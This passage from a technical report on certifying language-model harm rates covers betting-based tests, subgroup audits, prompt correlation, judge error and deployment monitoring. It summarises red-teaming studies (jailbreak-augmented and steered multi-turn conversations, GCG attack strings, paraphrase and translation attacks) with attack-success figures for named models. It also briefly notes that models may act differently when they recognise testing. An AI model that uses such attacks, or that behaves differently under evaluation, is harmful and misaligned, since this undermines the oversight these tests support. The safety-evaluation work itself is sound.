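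This method is too strict for a model whose harmful responses are spread evenly. If every prompt has a 0.1% chance of a harmful response, every subgroup is below 1%, but the model can't pass a test that requires an overall rate below 0.05%. To tell this model from one that always responds harmfully to a few prompts, the evaluator has to repeat prompts or know which ones are alike.

Repeating every prompt many times takes a lot of compute. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few attempts per prompt to predict which apparently safe prompts will fail if repeated more often. On the AIRBench prompts, the tenth ranked most likely to fail contained 25.4% of the hidden failures found later for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10% for a random tenth. An evaluator who repeated only those prompts would still miss about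 three-quarters of the hidden failures for Qwen and four-fifths for Gemma.

### Searching for a bad subgroup

An evaluator can instead search for groups where the model does badly. But the worst of many groups tends to look worse than it is, because bad luck helped make it the worst. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) therefore uses about half of the examples to select suspicious groups and the other half to check them.

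The method often misses real differences between groups when samples are small. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, it confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points between two groups in fewer than 10% of runs. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the method to confirm it about 80% of the time. An audit of this size that finds no difference is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

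Testing by betting makes it unnecessary to split the data. The evaluator picks a group before seeing the next response, so each response tests an earlier choice and can then inform the next one. Zhou and colleagues build their audits on this. They call whoever conducts the search, a person or a program, the auditor, and they test two hypotheses:

- **The model's null:** every subgroup with at least a minimum share of all prompts meets the performance target.
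- **The auditor's null:** within a budget of *m* prompts, the auditor reaches a point after which every subgroup they pick is below the target.

Rejecting the model's null means that the model has a failure. Rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this particular audit.

The audit needs a minimum share because almost any model fails on some tiny set of prompts. The minimum share also determines what the audit can miss. The scam prompts are 5% of one category, but with twelve equal categories they are about 0.4% of all prompts, so a whole-population audit with a 5% minimum share would not count them as a failure.

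### The bets on each hypothesis

The auditor tests the model's null hypothesis by betting that the next response will be a failure, and rejects it when the wealth from these bets exceeds 20. Zhou and colleagues compare several e-processes, including one with a fixed bet and an adaptive one that updates its estimate of the failure rate after each response.

Another version divides the initial stake among bets that start at different times. While the auditor is still learning where the model fails, many of the subgroups it chooses will be below the harm threshold, and a bet that starts immediately loses money on them. Bets that start later avoid those losses. The idea comes from changepoint detection, the study of how to detect that a process has changed.

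To reject the auditor's null, the auditor waits until the budget is spent and then bets that the chosen subgroups will meet the target. At a 1% threshold, with the fixed bet on 0.1% and a budget of 40, a model with no harmful responses passes after about 370 prompts. Certifying twelve categories requires far more prompts but supports a much stronger claim.

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass the model before the budget is spent. Two audits can be identical through prompt *m* − 1, after which the auditor finds a failure and stays with it in the first but never finds one in the second. Any decision made before prompt *m* is equally likely in both. If a test passes the model that early at most 5% of the time in the first audit, the same limit applies in the second, where passing the model would be correct.

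The auditor can run both tests at the full 5% level because the two hypotheses can't both be true. If no subgroup is below the target, the auditor can't have found one that is.

### When a pass means the model is robust

However, both hypotheses are false when the model has a bad subgroup that the auditor doesn't find. Passing the model is then not a statistical error, because the auditor's null is false. So the 5% guarantee doesn't protect against passing a model with an undetected bad subgroup, which is the most important mistake for a certificate to prevent.

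A pass is informative about every large enough subgroup only if the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, meaning that whenever a bad subgroup exists, the performance of the subgroups the auditor picks converges to a value below the target. Zhou and colleagues prove that for such an auditor, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is true exactly when the model's null is false. If the auditor ends up picking only bad subgroups, then a bad subgroup exists, and if one exists, consistency ensures that the auditor ends up picking only bad ones.

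Some strategies do meet this condition, such as sampling at random and fitting a model whose estimates converge to the true performance on each prompt. But the theorem doesn't specify how large the budget must be. In the fraud example, random sampling within the category produces a harmful response about the scam once in 200 prompts on average. After 40 prompts, there is an 82% chance that the auditor hasn't seen one, and after 250 prompts the chance is still 29%.

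A cleverer search can do better in particular cases, but probably not in general. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) cites a proof that finding disadvantaged subgroups defined by combinations of attributes is equivalent to agnostic learning, the problem of finding the rule that best fits the data even if no available rule fits perfectly. Researchers believe this problem has no efficient solution except for the simplest kinds of subgroups.

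### What the audits found

Zhou and colleagues first tested their methods on 448 science questions from the GPQA benchmark, using simulated scores and a target of 85% accuracy. Biology and physics met the target. In three versions of the test, chemistry had a planted failure, with accuracy of 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% depending on its severity, and a fourth version had no failure. They repeated each setting 100 times. Each audit used at most 250 questions, and a pass was possible only after 40.

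The adaptive auditor had no subject labels for the questions. It trained a small neural network on their text to predict where the model would fail, retrained it after every answer, and concentrated on the questions where the network predicted the worst performance. With this auditor, the e-process that combined adaptive estimates with staggered starts detected failures most often. Auditors with a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly across known groups, found far fewer failures and often passed flawed models. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such a pass for evidence of robustness.

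Nearly all the work of the audit is in finding the subgroup where the model fails. An auditor who already knew where the failure was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. Similarly, in the scam example, an evaluator who already suspected the scam could show that its harm rate is above 1% with about 21 prompts on average, if they bet on the right rate.

When the model had no failure, every method passed it most of the time. The better auditors needed many more questions to pass it, because they kept finding the model's weakest areas, where evidence for a pass builds up slowly. A quick pass may therefore mean that the auditor is bad at finding those areas.

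These planted failures were much larger than a hidden 5% subgroup. Chemistry made up 187 of the 448 questions, so in the most severe version the model's overall accuracy could be at most 75%, even if it answered every non-chemistry question correctly. A plain random sample would have shown that this model missed the target.

The second experiment is closer to the case where a good average hides bad categories. Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With a target of 83%, 11 of the 28 categories failed.

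Over 40 repetitions, the same combination of adaptive estimates and staggered starts again detected the failure most often and with the fewest comparisons. Only an auditor that had been told about a poor category did better. The adaptive auditor sampled less accurate categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between accuracy and sampling frequency. It saw only the text of each note and the definition of the information to extract, so it didn't need a list of suspicious categories. However, this search was much easier than finding one rare scam, because 11 of the 28 categories were bad.

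Both results also depend on a pool of realistic cases to sample from. If the auditor writes the prompts or generates them with a language model, the audit covers the population of prompts produced that way rather than the real one. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failure found this way may affect a group smaller than the minimum share, and that finding no failures doesn't show that the model has none on real prompts.

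### Fixing a distribution over conversations

Another approach is to specify exactly how to generate the prompts and then certify the harm rate under that procedure. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for conversations of five user messages. They measure the probability of a catastrophic response. They argue that asking whether such a response is possible doesn't help compare models, because some conversation can produce one from any model.

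Their main evaluation covers 68 harmful aims, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each aim, language models wrote 100 related but less harmful questions, and Wang and colleagues linked questions with similar meanings in a network. They then defined four ways to generate a conversation:

- pick questions at random, adding a jailbreak to each with 20% probability;
- follow a path of linked questions;
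- follow such a path, but end close to the harmful aim;
- move towards the aim after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

They sampled 50 conversations for each aim and method, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and computed a 95% confidence interval for the probability of at least one catastrophic response. The table shows the median lower and upper limits of these intervals across the cybercrime aims for four models from 2025.

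| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Linked path | Path ending near the aim | Adapts to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

None of these results comes close to certifying a model at 1%. With 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7.1% even if no response is catastrophic. Getting it below 1% would take 368 conversations without a catastrophic response using these two-sided intervals, or 299 using a one-sided test. A certificate would also have to cover all 68 aims, and the median is a poor guide to the worst one. An evaluator could treat each aim as a category and use the betting tests, counting each whole conversation as one response.

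The intervals are more useful for showing that a model is unsafe, as with DeepSeek-R1, whose median lower limit was 72.1%. *BEAVER* (2025) gives a similar result from 300 sampled prompts per task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy task were risky for each of five models.

Sampling is less informative when harmful responses are rare. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), it typically gives a lower limit of zero on the probability of harmful output for models trained to be safe. The paper instead steers the model towards harmful text in a way that still gives a rigorous lower limit on that probability for the unsteered model. A higher lower limit can help prove that a model is unsafe, but it can't help certify that the model is below a harm threshold, which requires an upper limit.

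The table also shows that results depend on the chosen distribution. Claude Sonnet 4 looks much safer when the questions are in random order than when they lead towards the aim, while DeepSeek-R1 does worst with random questions and jailbreaks. No method is hardest for every model, so a certificate under one method doesn't apply to the others.

A fixed distribution is the better basis for the certificate, because its 5% guarantee covers false certification. Anyone can repeat the test, and the claim doesn't depend on how good the auditor was. However, someone has to choose the distribution, and an average over it can hide a bad subgroup. An adaptive audit is better at finding such subgroups, and its proof of a failure is as sound as any in this report. But passing the audit is much less valuable, because nobody can yet measure how strong an auditor is. Zhou and colleagues leave that measurement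 to future work.

### Covering many subgroups at once

An evaluator who cannot list the dangerous categories may still be able to name attributes that might matter, such as language or prompt length. For this case, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows how to estimate the worst average loss over all subgroups of at least a given size. For large data sets, this amounts to predicting the harm rate for each combination of attributes and averaging over the part of the population where the predicted rates are highest.

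They also reverse the question and ask for the smallest subgroup size at which the worst case is still acceptable. In the fraud category, this size is 55%, because a subgroup made up of all the scam prompts and enough others to reach that size has a harm rate of exactly 1%. The category passes as a whole, but a subgroup with half of its prompts can fail. Publishing this figure with a certificate would give readers a useful warning, but the method only finds it if the chosen attributes separate the scam prompts from the others. Otherwise the category looks uniform, with a harm rate of about 0.6%.

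*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives confidence limits that hold for a whole collection of subgroups at once. The collection can be infinite if it is simple enough, such as all intervals of a numerical attribute. The limits are too loose for a 1% threshold. In an example with 4,000 observations and 1,275 overlapping intervals, the audited predictions were designed to be right 90% of the time, but the method could guarantee only that accuracy was at least 80.2% in every interval covering a fifth of the range.

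The guarantee also assumes a large sample of fixed size. In one simulation with 100 observations, false certificates occurred in 14.5% of runs instead of the intended 10%. An evaluator who wants to stop early would need a different method.

### Dangers outside the list

The evaluator can add a thirteenth category, "everything else", for prompts from real traffic that fit none of the twelve. Certifying this category bounds the average harm rate across those prompts, but not the rate for each kind of prompt within it.

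The same sample can also be used to estimate the chance that the next prompt reveals an undiscovered danger. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) addresses the same problem for software defects, using an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next user meets a new defect is roughly the number of defects seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If three types of harm each occur exactly once in 1,000 prompts from real traffic, the estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new type is 0.3%.

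They describe this estimate as a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it was at least as high as the true value in just 53% of samples. It is also zero when testers have found no defects, even though 1,000 harmless responses are compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.3%. The estimate can help the evaluator decide whether to keep searching, but it can't replace a test with a 5% error level.

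When a search turns up a suspicious group, such as the scam prompts, the evaluator can add it as a new category. The new category's betting game must start with a wealth of 1 and use only new prompts, because the old ones made the group look suspicious. The boundary of 20 is still enough however many categories the evaluator adds, because the certificate requires every category to pass. But the evaluator must not remove or redefine a category after seeing its results, since a bad category could then disappear from the list instead of blocking the certificate.

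## Which dependent prompts and judging errors make a certificate false?

A category's test keeps its 5% error level only if every response from an unsafe category has at least a 1% chance of being harmful, whatever the earlier responses were. The judge must also recognise harmful responses. Groups of similar prompts can break the first condition, and a lenient judge breaks the second. Either can raise the false certification rate far above 5%, even if the evaluator has listed every dangerous category.

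### When past results may guide the sampling

The evaluator may use past results to choose which category to sample next, because the next fraud prompt is still a random draw from the fraud category. Using past results to choose prompts within a category can make the certificate false. Suppose half of the fraud prompts are about investments and have a harm rate of 2%, while the other half never produce harmful responses, so the category's harm rate is exactly at the 1% threshold. An evaluator who drops investment prompts after the first harmful response will see only harmless responses from then on. The fixed bet recovers from one harmful response, so the test is sure to certify the category eventually.

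Weighting can correct this. If the evaluator draws investment prompts 10% of the time instead of 50%, each harmful response to one has to count five times. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the same principle to estimating a model's average performance from a fixed pool of test items. It uses past results to pick the most informative items and divides each correction by the item's probability of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every remaining item has some minimum chance of being picked. In experiments, it reached a target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated items than earlier methods, and its intervals stayed anytime-valid.

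### Fifty paraphrases of one template

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing names, details or wording. Suppose 2% of the templates in a category always draw a harmful response and the rest never do. The harm rate is 2%, so the category should fail. But the test runs 50 paraphrases of each template before moving to the next.

The first 299 prompts then cover only six templates. The probability that none of the six is bad, and so all 299 responses are harmless, is 0.98^6, or about 89%. But the evaluator believes the chance of a false certificate is at most 5%.

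A betting test does little better. The fixed bet on 0.1% certifies after 332 harmless responses, which cover seven templates, so it falsely certifies 87% of the time. If the first paraphrase of a template gets a harmless response, the other 49 are certain to as well, so the evaluator wins 49 more bets at odds meant for a 1% risk. On average, the wealth grows by 54% per template, although it should not grow at all in an unsafe category.

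Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured a similar failure in a betting test that monitors a time-series forecasting model's errors for signs of change. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so the data used to score one forecast share 95 of 96 values with the data for the next. In simulations where nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 of 60 runs with overlapping data, compared with 2 or 3 of 60 when every forecast had fresh data, as a 5% error level allows. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee.

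The equivalent fix here is to send one prompt per independently drawn template. With 299 templates, the chance of falsely certifying the example category falls to 0.2%, and it is at most 5% for any category with a harm rate of 1% or more.

The evaluator can also send all 50 paraphrases but place only one bet per template, using the share of harmful responses as a graded score. At the usual 90% stake, a template with no harmful responses multiplies the wealth by 1.009, a template with one in 50 multiplies it by 0.991, and a wholly harmful one multiplies it by 0.1. A single harmful response therefore reduces the wealth much less than before. If every response has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, the test needs about 370 templates on average instead of 445, but it uses about 18,400 responses. This is worthwhile only if templates are much more expensive than responses. However many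 paraphrases the evaluator sends, the test needs at least 299 templates, because 1% of templates might be wholly harmful.

### How much real test sets repeat themselves

Statisticians describe clustering by the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 1 if all members of a group give the same result and 0 if membership tells nothing about the result. With groups of *m*, the number of independent observations that the data are worth is the actual number divided by the design effect,

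1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

In the template example ρ is 1 and *m* is 50, so 299 responses are worth about six.

Real benchmarks vary a lot in how correlated their questions are. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions that share a rule averaged 0.896, which makes the benchmark equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions, about a fortieth of its size. The dangerous-capability questions in *FUSE* (2026) overlap much less. After near-duplicates are removed, 200 questions count as 162, and all of the redundancy comes from one of the four sources.

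AdvBench is more of a concern because it may contain too few distinct requests to certify even one category at 1%. By Kaur's calculation, its 520 prompts are enough if the trials are approximately independent. But *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the prompts are near-identical to others, which leaves fewer than 286 without a near-duplicate. The total number of distinct requests also depends on how many groups the near-identical prompts form.

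It is safer to group the prompts by how they were produced and place one bet per group than to multiply 299 by an estimated design effect. The design effect depends on ρ, which can't be estimated from the results if every response so far is harmless, because the results don't vary. Comparing the prompts' wording finds near-duplicates, but prompts with little wording in common can still fail together.

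### A fixed benchmark or a population of prompts

Many evaluators draw their prompts from a fixed benchmark. Drawing them in random order prevents runs of paraphrases and supports a claim about the benchmark itself, even if the benchmark is repetitive.

The claim even takes fewer prompts than usual. Suppose a category has 1,000 items, each of which always gives the same result, and the evaluator wants to show that fewer than ten draw harm. If the category is unsafe, each harmless item removed raises the share of harmful items among the rest, so 258 clean responses are enough instead of 299. A betting test must update its odds in the same way. After *n* responses, *k* of them harmful, an unsafe category has at least 10 − *k* harmful items among the remaining 1,000 − *n*, so the next bet must be fair at a harm rate of (10 − *k*)/(1,000 − *n*).

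A claim about other prompts also requires that the items were sampled from the wider population. If the 1,000 items are independent draws from real fraud requests, then taking them in random order also gives independent draws, and the ordinary test applies, with 299 clean responses. If an author wrote the items or assembled them from several collections, no amount of testing on them gives a 5% guarantee for other prompts. For example, the 200 questions in *FUSE* come from four sources, which contribute 84, 66, 34 and 16 questions, so their average reflects that mixture. *FUSE* also notes that a study can't itself measure whether a model saw the study's items during training.

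*CELEUS* first builds an interval for the average over the pool, then widens it to cover the population the pool came from. The widening depends on the size of the pool, so testing more items from the same pool doesn't reduce it. It is calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose for rare events. If half of the 5% error level is assigned to this step, a pool of 1,000 items adds 4.7 percentage points. The pool would need about 21,900 items to bring the widening below 1 percentage point.

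### Repeated responses and conversations

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless response once and a harmful one later. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of a harmful response, and the category's harm rate is the average of these probabilities. Sending one prompt 299 times and getting no harmful response shows only that this prompt's probability is below 1%.

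Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses to a prompt it will take to get the first unsafe one. Their guarantee allows any dependence among responses to the same prompt, but requires the prompts to be independent draws. A certificate allows the same dependence and has the same requirement if the evaluator places one bet per prompt. A given number of responses yields the most precise estimate of the harm rate when each answers a different prompt, so repeating prompts makes sense only if new ones are scarce.

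Repeating a prompt can add little information. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to two models five times each at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness. For one model, 98% of the repeats differed in wording, but neither model went from a safe response to an unsafe one on any request. Repeats would vary more at higher temperatures.

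New wordings had a larger effect. The researchers put each request into four other forms, such as a paraphrase and a Chinese translation, and tested five models. Between 5% and 13% of the requests that were safe in the original form were unsafe in at least one other. Failures were still correlated across forms. If they had been independent, 26–58% of the requests would have failed in at least one of the five forms, but only 12–28% did. A rewording therefore provides more new evidence than a repetition but less than a new prompt.

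The original wording drew about as many unsafe responses on average as any other form, so testing it alone does not underestimate the harm rate. The paper calls the original wording an optimistic estimate of a model's vulnerability, but this is true only of the share of requests that fail in at least one form. To cover users who rephrase a refused request, the evaluator should treat a request and all its rewordings as one trial, and count the trial as harmful if any of the responses is harmful.

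Conversations need the same treatment. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the unit of analysis should be the whole interaction, because each response depends on the conversation so far and the user adapts to the answers. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 conversations of five turns and all 300 responses are harmless. Counting each response as a trial would give enough evidence to certify the category, but counting each conversation as one trial gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the share of conversations with a harmful response.

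The certificate also has to state which unit the threshold applies to, such as a response or a conversation. If each response has an independent 0.3% chance of being harmful, about 1.5% of five-turn conversations will contain a harmful response, so the model meets a 1% threshold per response but exceeds it per conversation.

### What a faulty judge does to the threshold

Let *p* be the true harm rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity, which is the probability that it flags a harmful response, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a harmless one. The judge then flags responses at the rate

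*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If the judge catches 80% of harmful responses and raises no false alarms, the observed rate is 80% of the true rate. Showing that the observed rate is below 1% therefore certifies only that the true rate is below 1.25%. To certify that the true rate is below 1%, the evaluator has to show that the observed rate is below 0.8%, which takes 373 clean responses instead of 299.

Misses make false certificates more likely, while false alarms that the evaluator doesn't correct for only make the test stricter. But false alarms also increase the number of responses needed. With *s* at 80% and *f* at 0.5%, a category with a true harm rate of 1% has an observed rate of about 1.3%, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has an observed rate of about 0.6%. Telling these apart takes at least 1,190 responses on average, even if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly, compared with 445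 for a perfect judge. A person can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged response. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 332 harmless responses would require only about seven checks.

Harmful responses that the judge misses are much harder to find, because they are among hundreds of responses marked harmless. Asking the same judge again helps little. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings on one benchmark, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

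If the judge's sensitivity is unknown, a certificate requires at least 299 human labels per category, because the judge might miss every harmful response and only the human labels could then reveal a harm rate of 1%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), which develops anytime-valid tests for comparing two versions of a model, likewise concludes that a judge can guide human labelling but can't replace it. It cites a proof that one common way of combining judge and human labels saves at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

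### The price of estimating the judge's errors

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a threshold γ. People label a small calibration set, the judge labels the same responses, and the comparison gives estimates of *s* and *f*. The judge then labels a much larger set alone. The estimates turn γ into a threshold for the observed rate,

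γ′ = *f* + (*s* − *f*)γ,

and the evaluator certifies the model if the observed rate is below

γ′ − 1.645 √(γ′(1 − γ′)/*n* + γ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − γ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀).

Here *n* is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the calibration set. The second and third terms under the root allow for uncertainty about the judge. They don't shrink as *n* grows, so adding more judge labels has limited benefit.

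The guarantee holds only for sample sizes fixed in advance. An evaluator who recalculated the result after every label and stopped at the first success would raise the false certification rate, just as repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value raises the false positive rate. The guarantee is also approximate, although the paper describes it as finite-sample control. The theorem bounds the false certification rate by 5% plus a term that vanishes only as all three sample sizes grow.

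Feng and colleagues ran simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a 25% threshold, repeated 1,000 times. They also tested small toxicity classifiers on two collections of online comments, and the safety of responses from the model Alpaca-7B. The false certification rate stayed within 5%. When the judge was accurate, the test certified good models more often than a test using only the human labels. With a poor judge, such as one with *s* at 95% and *f* at 50%, it did the same or worse.

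A test that knew the judge's true error rates always did better than one that had to estimate them. The researchers call this difference the "oracle gap". Prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the judge's average without modelling *s* and *f*, usually narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

In one of their examples, a small calibration set led the test to certify a classifier whose true error rate was 41%, above the 30% threshold. By bad luck, the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate from 25 human labels was 53%, which raised the threshold for the observed rate to 67%. The observed rate was 45%, so the classifier passed. A test using only those 25 labels correctly did not certify it.

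The method is poorly suited to a threshold of 1%. Feng and colleagues derive a condition, for large samples, under which the judge makes the test more powerful than the human labels alone:

(*s* − *f*)² > [γ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*p* + (1 − γ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*)] / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

At a threshold of 25% and a true rate of 10%, a judge with *s* at 95% and *f* at 5% meets the condition. At a threshold of 1% and a true rate of 0.1%, a judge with no false alarms would have to catch more than 99% of harmful responses, and a judge with no misses would have to flag fewer than about 0.1% of harmless ones. The approximation also fails at such low rates, because a calibration set of 100 responses from a model with a true rate of 0.1% contains no harmful response 90% of the time, and then *s* can't be estimated. The paper says its normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggests exact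 limits instead.

Exact limits also allow an anytime-valid version. Suppose people have confirmed 100 harmful responses and the judge catches 95 of them. Its sensitivity is then at least 87.4%, with 99% confidence. The evaluator can run the betting test against an observed rate of 0.874% at a 4% error level, with a boundary of 25. The two error probabilities total at most 5%, whatever the false-alarm rate and whenever the evaluator stops. The zero-tolerance version needs 367 clean responses instead of 299.

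Finding 100 harmful responses is difficult. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 100,000 prompts to produce them, so the evaluator would take them from less safe models. That only works if the judge is as good at catching the tested model's harmful responses as theirs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration across models depends on the judge making the same errors on every model.

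### What counts as harmful

This assumption can fail badly, partly because judges define harm differently. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked two older Llama models with GCG, a method that adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request. They then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses. One of the researchers also labelled every response using a written guideline and found 48 harmful. The two models' harm rates were 4.2% and 5.0% by the researcher's labels, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

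The table shows the errors of four judges, measured against the human labels. The last column applies the formula above to a category at the 1% threshold.

| Judge | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Observed rate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 992 (2.7%) | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 (94%) | 20 of 992 (2.0%) | 2.9% |
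| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 (56%) | 6 of 992 (0.6%) | 1.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 (27%) | 45 of 992 (4.5%) | 4.8% |

Three of the four judges flag more than 1% of harmless responses, so an evaluator who used their verdicts uncorrected would almost never certify even a perfectly safe model. Correcting for the errors doesn't make OpenAI Moderation, the weakest judge, practical to use. Its observed flag rates for a category with a 1% harm rate and a perfectly safe one differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and telling them apart would take more than 50,000 responses.

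A classifier's sensitivity can change between models. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 (77%) but only 10 of 26 from Llama-3 (38%). Suppose an evaluator checks all flagged responses by hand and assumes the sensitivity is exactly 77%, but it is actually 38% for the model being tested. The zero-tolerance test then requires 387 clean responses, and it certifies a category with a harm rate of 1% about 23% of the time.

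Of the 16 responses from Llama-3 that this classifier missed, 14 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Whether these count as misses depends partly on how harm is defined. When a model answers a request for fake news with an obviously absurd story, some judges count it as harmful and others call it parody. The human guideline counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm, but counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

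The measured harm rate depends on the cutoff, even with one judge and one set of scores. When a judge rated the responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Choosing the cutoff after seeing the scores could turn a failing category into a passing one, so an evaluator has to fix the definition of harm, the judge and the cutoff before testing, and state them in the certificate.

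## Does a certificate still hold after deployment?

A certificate applies only to the responses the evaluator collected, so it puts no limit on the harm rate after the test ends. If the rate changed during the test, the certificate's meaning depends on the type of bets used. Fixed bets and mixtures of them support the claim that the average rate up to certification was below the threshold. Adaptive bets, such as the plug-in, support only the weaker claim that the rate was below the threshold at some point during the test.

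Even the stronger claim can be correct after the harm rate has risen above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the harm rate is 0.1% for 900 prompts and 4% for the next 100. The average over all 1,000 prompts is 0.49%, so a certificate issued at that point would be correct, although the current rate is four times the threshold.

### What changes the harm rate

According to Xie, a deployed model's behaviour can change when the developer updates it, rewrites the system prompt, or connects new tools and document sources, and when users learn which wordings get an answer and share them. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so its harm rate can differ from the certified rate as soon as it is deployed.

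A category's harm rate can rise even when the model and the way users word their prompts stay the same, because the mix of prompts within the category can change. In the earlier fraud example, prompts about one scam have a harm rate of 10% and make up 5% of the category, and the category's overall rate is about 0.6%. If the scam becomes popular and its share grows to 15%, the category's rate rises to about 1.6%. The rate crosses the 1% threshold when the scam's share passes 9.1%.

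If the evaluator knows when a change happened, such as a model update, the simplest response is to certify again with new prompts and a starting wealth of 1. With twelve categories at 0.1%, that takes about 5,340 prompts on average. Gradual changes in traffic have no specific date, and developers don't always announce updates, so the evaluator also needs a way to detect changes.

### Why monitoring reverses the hypothesis

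The evaluator had to reject the hypothesis that a category was unsafe before issuing the certificate. A monitor starts from the opposite hypothesis, that the category is still below the threshold, and raises an alarm when the data contradict it. The monitor therefore has to limit false alarms.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) proposed this approach in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They test whether a model's average loss in use exceeds its loss before deployment by more than a chosen tolerance, and the same method works with a fixed limit such as 1%. They wanted alarms only for harmful changes, whereas most earlier tests reacted to any change in the data. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits and tested whether a small neural network's error rate had risen by 10%. Only one kind of distortion, which included moving the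 digit within the image, was consistently harmful, even though it is arguably the mildest to a human eye.

Silence from such a monitor doesn't renew the certificate, because the monitor may simply have checked too few responses.

Reversing the bets of an old test isn't enough to make a good monitor. Suppose the evaluator bets on a harm rate of 3% against 1%. A harmful response triples the wealth, and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. While the true rate is 0.1%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.0193 per response. After 1,000 responses it has fallen by 19.3, which leaves about four billionths of the starting wealth.

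If the true rate then rises to 3%, the logarithm gains 0.0132 per response. The wealth first has to recover its losses and then reach 20, which takes

(19.3 + ln 20) / 0.0132 ≈ 1,690 responses.

A game that started at the moment of the change would need only about 230. The delay grows in proportion to the safe period, so after 10,000 safe responses it would be about 14,900. (These figures leave out overshoot, which adds about 30 responses to each.)

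Monitoring can be slow to detect a rise in harm partly because of the hypothesis it tests. When the harm rate drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running average since monitoring began, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still defines the risk this way. After 1,000 responses at a 0.1% harm rate, it takes 450 responses at 3% before the running average exceeds a 1% threshold. After 100,000 responses at 0.1%, it takes 45,000. Until then, even a perfect test of the running average should not raise an alarm.

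### Starting a new game at every response

The evaluator doesn't know when a change will happen, but can start a new game at every response and follow all of them. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe Gary Lorden's 1971 version, which raises an alarm as soon as any game reaches its boundary. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo extend the idea to e-processes and study two ways of combining the games.

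The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the wealth in all the games. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, uses the wealth of the most successful game. Neither requires the evaluator to store every game. If *L* is the factor by which the latest response multiplies a bet, the updates are

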